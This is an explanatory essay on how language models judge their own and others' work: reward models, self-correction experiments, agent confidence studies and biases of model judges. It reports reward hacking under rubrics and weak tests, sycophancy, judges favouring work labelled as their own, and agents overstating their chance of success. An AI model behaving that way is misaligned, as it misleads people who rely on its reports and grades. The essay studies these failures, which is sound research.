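# The limits of AI judgement: self-assessment, tone, negotiation and human review

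## What judgement means here, and how a language model produces one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models through assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, and companies increasingly let them work as agents, which send emails and place orders as well as drafting them. Much of this work calls for judgement, which here means deciding what is good, fitting or wise in a particular situation where no fixed rule settles the answer. How much judgement language models have, and why they fail when they show little, are open questions.

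Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop tells her assistant to write to the supplier about hinges that are nine days late. The assistant has to decide how firm to be and what to leave out. It might omit the fact that the workshop cannfinish a single cabinet until the hinges arrive, because this would show the supplier how dependent the workshop is. It also has to decide whether to send the letter at once or ask the owner first, for instance if the letter threatens to cancel the order.

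The owner is the assistant's principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. Her aims and the limits she sets, such as a budget or a rule on when to ask, make up its mandate. Here, as usual, the mandate leaves much unstated. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, addresses such gaps in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It asks the model to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to look for the goal behind it and for standards the person would not think to mention. The workshop owner wants a letter now, but her goal is to get hinges, and probably to keep a supplier who will still deal with her next spring.

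She could instead have given the assistant a rule to threaten cancellation after seven days. Askell and colleagues grant that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and leave less room for manipulation. But rules go wrong in situations their writers did not foresee. Judgement can adapt to those situations, but it is less predictable and transparent, and it is harder to tell afterwards whether the decision was a good one. This difficulty affects both how developers train models and how users check them.

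The letter combines three tasks that are easy to run together. Once a draft exists, the assistant can ask whether the order number is right and whether the text requests a new delivery date. This is self-assessment, a model's estimate of whether its own output is correct or good, and most of what it needs is on the page. A good self-assessor is also calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual success: of a hundred letters that it rates 80% likely to be free of errors, about eighty should be. (One fault in this area has its own name, the self-correction blind spot: a model fails to fix an error in its own output that it does fix when the same error appears to be someone else's.)

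To choose a tone, a model has to know about the reader as well as the text, since the same sentence can seem brisk to one reader and rude to another. A model can also get the tone wrong with its principal by telling her what pleases her instead of what is true or useful to her. Researchers call this sycophancy.

How hard to press depends on the other party's situation. If the supplier is holding the hinges back to serve a bigger customer, a firm letter may get them released. If a flood has closed its warehouse, the same letter gains nothing and damages goodwill.

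### From the next word to a verdict

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, across a vast body of text. To generate text, the model gives every possible token a probability, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model at this stage, called a base model, continues the text it is given, and the result is often a poor answer. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a base model names George W. Bush, then continues with senators, gambling law and calendar trivia.

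A language model generates a verdict the same way it generates any other text. If the owner asks whether the letter is too harsh, the model produces "yes, a little" token by token, just as it produced the letter, without using a separate grading program. Many current models write out some reasoning first, which gives the verdict more to build on, but they generate that reasoning in the same way. The quality of the verdict therefore depends heavily on what training has rewarded.

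One source of reward is human preference. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of questions with good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. These choices are used to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores any answer with a single number. Finally, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

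The reward model rests on a simple assumption about how people choose. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank two letters to the supplier, but the comparisons alone don't establish what score makes a letter good enough to send.

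The score is also a proxy for what people want, and a model trained too hard to maximise it can get high scores for worse answers. To guard against this, developers commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β × D, where D measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from their starting values. A larger β keeps the probabilities closer to those values.

The raters also see only the text they are comparing. Someone choosing between two letters to a hinge supplier does not know the workshop or the supplier, and she will never learn whether the hinges came. Her choice is therefore decent evidence of how a letter reads but very weak evidence of whether it would work.

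### Training on answers that a program can check

For some tasks developers don't need the reward model, because a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checks: proof software for mathematics and logic, tests that run the code, a database lookup for factual questions, and the result of a game. As Lambert describes the training, the model produces several answers to each of many questions, the algorithm adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and this short cycle repeats over the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. The model has no learned score to exploit, but it can still produce code that passes weak tests without being correct.

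The model learns from the differences between its attempts at a problem. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all sixteen fail, the algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another, so many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If the model writes sixteen letters to the supplier instead, some will surely be better than others, but no program can mark them.

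The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank by how good they are. The workshop's letter to its supplier about the hinges lacks at least four of these. Two people in the same office will disagree about how firm it should be, the reply takes days, and the workshop cannot send one supplier sixteen versions. Whether the hinges arrive may also have nothing to do with the letter. The timing is even harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened if the letter had gone out on Monday.

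*Verifiability*, another essay on the same idea, argues that training should make a task easier if the model can practise it by starting afresh, making many attempts and getting an automatic reward for each. Where a model can't practise, it has to rely on imitating people or on skill that carries over from tasks it did practise. The essay lists tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense among those that lag behind mathematics and code, and the supplier letter is one of these. Both essays are arguments about what training should make easy, and neither settles how far skill carries over. A model that has learned to reason carefully about proofs might also reason more carefully about suppliers.

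Developers can also extend rewards to open-ended work by writing a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and having a model judge (a language model that grades a model's output) assess each one. For the letter, the list might include the order number, a request for a new date and a courteous close. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from faults in the rubric. A weak judge may accept that a criterion has been met when a stronger one would not. But even with a strong judge, training can go wrong if the rubric favours letters that contain everything on the list but are worse as letters. The training signal about judgement therefore comes from the judgements of whoever wrote the criteria and of the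 model that applies them.

Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to establish. If the owner has not decided whether she wants the hinges or a refund, better measurement will not help. If the principal cares only about price, a bargaining task is easier to check, because anyone can read the final number.

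### Producing and evaluating are separate abilities

Writing a letter and judging whether a letter is good are separate abilities, and a model may be better at either. People often assume that judging is easier because it is in familiar puzzles such as sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many trial placements but checking a finished one takes a minute. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports the distinction with a proof about reward models that derive their scores from a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can become an accurate verifier even if its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

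If evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, a model can improve its work by drafting, criticising and redrafting, and developers can use one model to grade another. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), research on self-correction implicitly relies on this assumption, although the assumption is fragile when the checker is imperfect, and evaluating is sometimes harder.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that whether checking an answer is harder than producing one depends largely on how many answers are acceptable. If only one answer is correct, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking is no harder than producing. As the number of acceptable answers grows, producing one gets easier because any of them will do, but an evaluator still has to judge borderline cases. For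 example, a letter to a supplier has thousands of acceptable versions, so it is easy to write a passable one, but it may well be harder to judge whether a particular draft is slightly too harsh for that supplier.

How well a model can judge something also depends on what settles the question. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties that human judgement settles from properties that the world settles. A model that has learned from many readers can easily estimate from a letter's text whether it sounds courteous, but rereading the letter won't show whether it will get the supplier to deliver the hinges.

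### The terms of a bargain

Pressing a supplier often turns into bargaining. Suppose the workshop asks for a rush delivery of a new batch of hinges, and another firm would supply the same hinges for £5,000. The workshop will pay no more than that, so £5,000 is its reservation price, the worst price a party will accept. The supplier would rather keep its stock than sell for less than £4,000, so that is its reservation price. The bargaining zone is the range of prices between the two, where both sides gain from a deal. A deal at any price in the zone creates the same surplus, the total gain for both sides, which here is £1,000. At £4,300, the workshop gets £700 of it and the supplier gets £300.

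Suppose the supplier opens at £5,600 instead. The workshop will never pay that, but the figure can act as an anchor, an opening number that pulls later bargaining towards it, and the two may settle at £4,800 rather than £4,300. The surplus is still £1,000, but the workshop's share falls to £200.

The surplus can change. Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation*, a practical handbook, contrasts bargaining over a set amount with deals in which the sides share information and create more value to divide. If the workshop mentions that it needs only half the hinges this week, the supplier might save £200 on freight, which would lower its reservation price to £3,800 and raise the surplus to £1,200. But the supplier would also learn that half the order is urgent and might hold out for more, so the workshop has to judge what to disclose.

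Neither side can see the other's reservation price. The *reservation price* collection from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to start by asking what the other party will do if the deal falls through. It also warns that people misread their counterparts, and that someone who expects a tough opponent may lower their own reservation price for no good reason.

### Three explanations for bad judgement

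When a model makes a poor judgement, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the ability to make a good one. This is more likely if the model has every relevant fact and a clear request, but still gets the answer wrong however the user phrases the question and however long the model reasons. It is less likely if the same model judges well after a small change of framing, such as when the draft it is reviewing appears to be a colleague's.

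Another possibility is that the model has the ability, but training has given it too little signal about what good judgement is. Lambert describes a view that a base model has much latent ability and later training draws it out, though he thinks this fits light training better than the heavy training behind the leading models. If too little signal is the problem, failures should cluster on tasks where no check exists and lean towards whatever raters like, and they should shrink once developers reward the right thing. Equally bad judgement on tasks with plentiful, accurate feedback would be evidence against this explanation, as would good judgement on tasks unlike any the developers rewarded.

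The remaining explanation for a bad decision is missing information. Askell and colleagues list limited knowledge of the context among the main sources of bad behaviour in models, separately from a lack of the wisdom to turn values and knowledge into good actions. If missing information is the cause, the model should decide well once someone supplies the fact, and an experienced person with the same file should make the same mistake. If the model had the fact and ignored it, that is evidence against this explanation. The case is harder when the model lacked the fact and could have asked for it but did not. Knowing when to ask is part of judgement, so missing information only partly excuses the result.

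More than one explanation can apply to the same letter. Suppose the assistant threatens to cancel, and the supplier, whose warehouse has flooded, drops the workshop as a customer. If nothing in the file mentioned the flood and the assistant had no way to ask, it lacked the information it needed. If the file contained an email about the flood, the owner can show the model its letter next to that email and ask whether the tone was right. If the model now answers "far too harsh", it could make the judgement but did not apply it when writing, which suggests a problem with training. If it still answers that the tone was fine, it probably lacks the ability to make the judgement.

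## Checking its own reasoning: the self-correction experiments

The simplest way to test whether a model can judge its own work is to show it the work again and ask what is wrong with it. Researchers have done this mostly with arithmetic, trivia and code, where they know the right answers and can count the mistakes the model catches. The model usually has every fact it needs in these tests, so when it misses an error, it probably either lacks the ability to find it or was never trained to use that ability on its own output.

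### From confidence to correction

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. On trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, code and a word-prediction task, this confidence score helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Models judged their answers better still when they first saw several of their own alternative answers.

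However, the models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. Replacing one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated. Models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated at first, but a simple rescaling of their probabilities corrected much of this on several tests.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. This worked well on the kinds of question used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, though calibration there was poor. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that the models had not only learned which questions are hard for everyone.

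A model that doubts an answer may still be unable to improve it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their reasoning without outside feedback. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the models could not do so reliably, and some attempts made the answers worse. Song also cites a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no successful self-correction by models prompted to give themselves feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

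It may seem odd that checking can do harm, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and a review fixes 5 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 6 of the 80 right ones. The score falls to 79. In general, if a is the share of answers that are right at the start, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils, the review helps only if

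f × (1 − a) > s × a

For self-correction to improve on 80% accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. At 94% accuracy, it has to fix them at almost sixteen times that rate. Outside feedback helps because it shows which answers to leave alone.

The main change since 2023 is the rise of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length and are trained largely on problems whose answers can be checked. In training, such a model can make a mistake partway through, correct it and still earn the reward for a correct final answer. An experiment on where an error appears in a conversation gives some idea of how much difference this makes.

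### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) set out to separate errors a model cannot fix from errors it could fix but doesn't. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with markers showing which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. Tsui used those markers to present the same error in two ways.

In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. In the other, Tsui puts the same sentence in the user's message, and the model writes a fresh reply. A second model compares the final answer with the correct one. In the published example, the model ends its reply without comment when the "3" seems to be its own, but explains that the answer is 2 when the "3" comes from the user.

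Tsui ran this on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which another model had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems containing mistakes that a language model had really made. Let A_own be the share of cases in which the tested model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own reply, and A_user the share when the same error is in the user's message. The self-correction blind spot is then

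Blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user

A value of 0 means that the model corrects errors equally well in its own reply and in the user's message. A value of 1 means that it corrects some errors in the user's message but never recovers from the same errors in its own reply. If A_user is zero, Tsui also sets the blind spot to zero, because the model has shown no ability that it could be failing to use.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer on 97.4% of the school problems when the error was the user's and on 65.5% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. On the trivial questions its blind spot was 57%, even though it corrected nearly all of those errors when they were the user's. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models that do not write out reasoning first was 64.5%.

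Because the measure is a ratio, it can hide how able a model is. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, corrected 18.1% of the errors in the hardest set when they were the user's and 2.0% when they were its own. That gives a blind spot of 89%, but the model failed to correct more than four-fifths of them in both cases, so lack of ability is its larger problem.

Besides changing the error's apparent author, putting it in the user's message gives the model a new turn in which to respond, whereas the model can simply stop after an error in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects, and claims only that the error's role in the conversation matters.

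### Why "Wait" helps

Tsui next added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the school problems, the average share of right answers rose from 18% to 80%, not far below the 88% that the models reached when the error came from the user.

The word "Wait" contains no mathematics and does not point to the mistake, so the model must already have had what it needed to find and fix the error. This is good evidence that the model has an ability to correct itself that its normal way of continuing had not triggered. Some of the effect may come from preventing the model from stopping, since "But" and "However" also raised the share of right answers, to about 60%. "Wait" did much better than either, though, so the choice of word matters too.

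Every item in Tsui's three sets contains an error, so adding "Wait" could not make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one. The result therefore doesn't mean that people should add "Wait" to everything. On ordinary work, adding it would have to meet the condition in the previous formula.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the answers that developers use for fine-tuning. In five common collections, the median example contains no words like "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. People prefer polished answers when they write examples and when they choose between them, so the training data rarely includes an answer that contains a mistake and then corrects it.

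To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, which suggests that it had picked up a habit of checking. It became somewhat worse at correcting the user's errors in the two easier sets, but this explains little of the reduction in the blind spot, because it went from correcting 2% of its own apparent errors on school problems to correcting 36%.

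Reasoning models generally have a small blind spot, and some recover slightly more often from errors in their own replies than from the user's. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B allows a clean comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off, 79% with "Wait" added and 89% with reasoning on. Among the exceptions, a small reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. But the 64.5% average is a poor guide to current models that reason before they answer.

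It is also a poor guide to the mistakes that models make on their own. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models then fixed between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the test. These figures are a lower limit on how often the models could have corrected themselves but didn't. They may have been unable to fix the other errors, or may have needed a stronger prompt than seeing the text attributed to a user.

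Tsui also measured the average difference in two small models' internal activity between the two versions of an error, then subtracted it while each model processed an error in its own reply. On the school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate from 2% to 26%, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely changed this part of the activity, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

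Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation, which is best treated as an unreplicated preprint. They describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state carries over from one step of writing to the next, and combine the steps into a single matrix. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue: if the matrix acts repeatedly, disturbances die away when ρ is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to trigger correction if κ, its relative effect on the internal state, satisfies

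κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

They report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within about 3.2%. But wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, this threshold is zero or negative (0 at ρ = 1 and −0.2 at ρ = 1.5). Any word with any effect at all would pass it, which fits badly with the differences Tsui found between words. The proof also treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance in the model's internal state, although Tsui inserted both as fixed text.

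### Detecting, locating and fixing

Correcting an answer can involve noticing that it is wrong, finding the faulty step and producing a better answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tests these abilities separately. Three older models attempted 500 of the more complex problems from a collection of school mathematics, and Li kept the wrong solutions. He asked each model whether its solution was correct, then had it check and correct the solution with no help, with a hint about where the error was, and over up to three rounds of review. The hint came from the model's own attempt to locate the error, so it could be wrong.

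| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors left to correct | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Errors fixed without help | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Errors fixed with a hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Errors fixed within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

The strongest model, DeepSeek, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Most of DeepSeek's errors were in understanding or reasoning about the problem, while most of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, which are easier to correct on a second look. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its unaided correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which overlaps the intervals for the other two models.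 The explanation also relies on the models' own classification of their errors, although the study was testing whether they understand those errors.

Even if the pattern holds, stronger models are not necessarily worse at self-correction. Each model faced only the problems it had failed, and a model that solves 94% of the set has mostly hard ones left. A fairer comparison would give all three models the same errors.

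The gap between detecting errors and fixing them is clearer. Claude 3 Haiku recognised about one error in ten but fixed almost three in ten, so it must sometimes have reached the right answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the error. GPT-3.5 recognised four errors in five and fixed about one in four. Its detection score may overstate its ability, because Li tested only wrong solutions, and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Li's figures show DeepSeek's corrections rising from five to eight out of 30 with hints, which contradicts his conclusion that hints hurt every model.

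The large gains from three rounds need the same caution. DeepSeek fixed five errors without help, but it started with 470 correct answers. If the same review made just over 1% of those wrong, the new errors would cancel out the five it fixed.

### Review in a fresh session

If models correct a user's errors more readily than their own, an obvious remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation, where nothing indicates that the model wrote it. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote ten computer programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or something that would not work in the intended setting. The same model then reviewed the pieces under four conditions, three times each.

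The reviewer in a fresh session saw only the finished piece. Another reviewer also saw the original instructions, and a third had the whole conversation in which the model had produced the piece. The fourth condition added a second review in that same conversation. Song scored each review with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match planted errors) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review finds):

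F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original conversation 27.1%, the reviewer with the instructions 23.8%, and the second review in the same conversation 21.7%. Only the fresh session's lead over the second review is statistically reliable. Its lead over the single review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

The first version of Song's paper made stronger claims, based on the first of the three runs. In the second version, Song excluded one run of single self-reviews after finding that 92% of its reported problems appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he could not confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives. Song deserves credit for disclosing this, but without that run the results support only modest practical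 advice. Someone who wants a second review should start a new session, while for a first review it may not matter.

Reviewers missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition, which is more striking than the differences between conditions. They found about half of the factual errors at best, but no more than 18% of the errors about whether something would work in its intended setting. Those errors come closest to judgement in the sense used here, and the fresh session caught only 13% of them. Song's scoring probably makes the reviews look somewhat worse than they were, because it counted any reported problem that matched no planted error as a false alarm, even if the problem was real.

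### Confidence in longer tasks

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent may want to know whether to trust the result without redoing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict an agent's success on 100 programming tasks. Each task required changes to existing code and took an agent up to about 15 minutes. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished change. Some of the agents that read the finished change were told to look for bugs first.

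| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every average is far too high. Lowering all the estimates would improve calibration, but it would not help an owner decide which work to check unless successful work also received higher confidence than failed work. Given a random success and a random failure, a useless estimate ranks the success higher half the time. After reading the finished code, the reviewers ranked the success higher 58% of the time with GPT, 55% with Claude and 51% with Gemini. The estimates made before the work were slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, though the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. Seeing a plausible solution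 apparently made the reviewers more confident without helping them much to distinguish success from failure.

In one case, an agent had to make a library catalogue display an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave it 25%. The change failed. For Claude and Gemini, the bug hunt lowered confidence more on failed work than on successful work, as a useful check should, although neither difference is statistically reliable. For GPT, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on both, so rescaling the original estimates would have calibrated them better than the bug hunt did.

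Missing information explains part of this. The reviewers could read the code but could not run it, and an experienced programmer would also miss bugs that way. But a well-calibrated reviewer would allow for what it could not check. Self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own work too highly, does not account for the result. GPT favoured its own code, but Gemini rated GPT's code higher than its own. Consulting several models might not have helped much. Before the work began, all three gave the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

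*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results for agents built on GPT-5.1. Their confidence exceeded their success rate on all five sets of tasks and with all three methods of eliciting confidence. When predictions were grouped by confidence, the average gap between confidence and success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

Not every recent model is overconfident on every task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. Lee chose the texts to defy stereotypes, so the most formal one was by the 17-year-old. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but only 67% confident on average. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing,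 but was 88% confident. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not predict a better answer, and for some it predicted a worse one. Three texts on one topic are too few to show how these models behave in general, but the task resembles judging people more than a mathematics problem does.

Lee also tried reminding the models that writers adapt their style to their audience. This raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and brought another to a perfect score, so both could use the idea when reminded of it. The three weakest models showed no detectable improvement. After Lee revealed the true authors, one model's explanations cited its own stereotypes as a cause in 68 of 114 cases. That model had the lowest accuracy and highest confidence when it was given only the texts.

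## Grading finished work: model judges against expert readers

A model judge can grade work it did not write, so a model's tendency to miss errors in its own replies matters less here. The question is whether its grades match those of experts. Developers use these grades to compare models and to tell agents when to revise, often without anyone reading the work.

### How a model judge works

The judge receives a prompt containing the work, usually with the original request and a rubric. Depending on the prompt, it picks the better of two answers, gives a score, or answers yes or no on each criterion. A pairwise choice, like a reward model's comparisons, does not show whether either answer is good enough.

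Model judges use rating scales differently, so a 4 out of 5 from one may not mean the same as a 4 from another. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five model judges scored 950 responses to creative prompts. Their scores often differed, but any two judges had opposite preferences in at most 8.4% of quality comparisons, so their rankings are safer to use than their scores.

To compare a judge with a person, researchers need to allow for agreement by luck. Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 80 of 100 letters. If both did so at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far the actual agreement p_o exceeds this chance level p_e:

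κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If the two agree on 84 letters, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For scores, researchers often use a weighted version in which a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. *iRULER* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a judge's essay scores with those of two English tutors.

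A kappa of 0.6 between a model judge and experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and three model judges marked which rubric criteria were met in answers to 101 professional tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.605 and 0.603, about as well as a second expert would have. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored somewhat lower, at 0.535.

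The rubric already listed what a good answer contains, so these judges only had to check whether each item was there. Their success may not carry over to other work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreement with people varied substantially with the model, the material, the quality being judged and the prompt.

### Order, length and authorship

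Model judges have well-known biases. One is position bias, where the order of two answers affects which one wins. An evaluator can detect it by swapping the answers and repeating the comparison. Judges also tend to rate longer answers higher, even if the extra length adds nothing.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgements. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge work that contained none of their own prose. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as a character or an event, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two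 other qualities, with no label showing which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the largest gap, at 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, self-preference across eight judges was effectively zero, at 0.003 points. They excluded two judges that put over four-fifths of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Including those two raised the estimate to 0.18, although another analysis of all ten found no reliable effect.

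They then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and showed each one under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". On average, scores were 0.43 points higher under the first label than under the second, whichever model had made the selection. A repeat with 90 research proposals found a smaller difference of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, though the "own" label slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

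Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. The judge may simply be unable to tell which is right. They therefore measured how often the same judge also chose a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and took the difference:

self-preference = P(own wrong answer wins) − P(another model's wrong answer wins)

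Across nine datasets and 16 mostly older models, uncertainty about the answers accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had found. On a reading test, for example, Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning on average, and 6.5 percentage points of that remained after subtracting the effect of uncertainty.

Most of the bias measured in earlier studies therefore reflected the judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones. The effect of the labels is different, because the judges had rated the same work equally without them. It resembles the result of the self-correction experiments, where whether a model fixed an error depended on who appeared to have made it. Leaving authorship out of the prompt is an easy precaution.

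### What the judge needs to see

A judge may also go wrong because its prompt leaves out information it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this directly in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave the same judge the same work with and without the material the work had to be consistent with, such as a source article, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

In one case, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and said it could not determine the cost from them. The judge read this answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. With the passages in the prompt, it pointed out that the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. No judge could have found this error from the answer alone, which was fluent and suitably cautious.

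Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. Three model judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive of the three, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing documents.

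Judges without the source also flagged correct sentences as faulty. On 632 sentences from news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones without the article, compared with 84% and 31% with it. Some of these false alarms come from the method, since Gemini judged each summary three times and a sentence counted as flagged if any of the three readings flagged it. The missing article explains why Gemini could not tell faulty sentences from correct ones, but not why it flagged so many of both.

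Extra material helped the judge only when it suited the task. Adding a good human-written summary to a prompt that already included the article raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated anything absent from the summary as unsupported, although a summary can reasonably leave things out. On questions with a single right answer, balanced accuracy was 91.9% with a reference answer and 85.2% with the source material. For open-ended work such as the supplier letter, a single good example is a poor standard for grading other attempts.

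In a question-answering test, the judge found 98% as many errors with only the three source sentences closest to each claim as it did with the full source. Those sentences made up 11% of the source.

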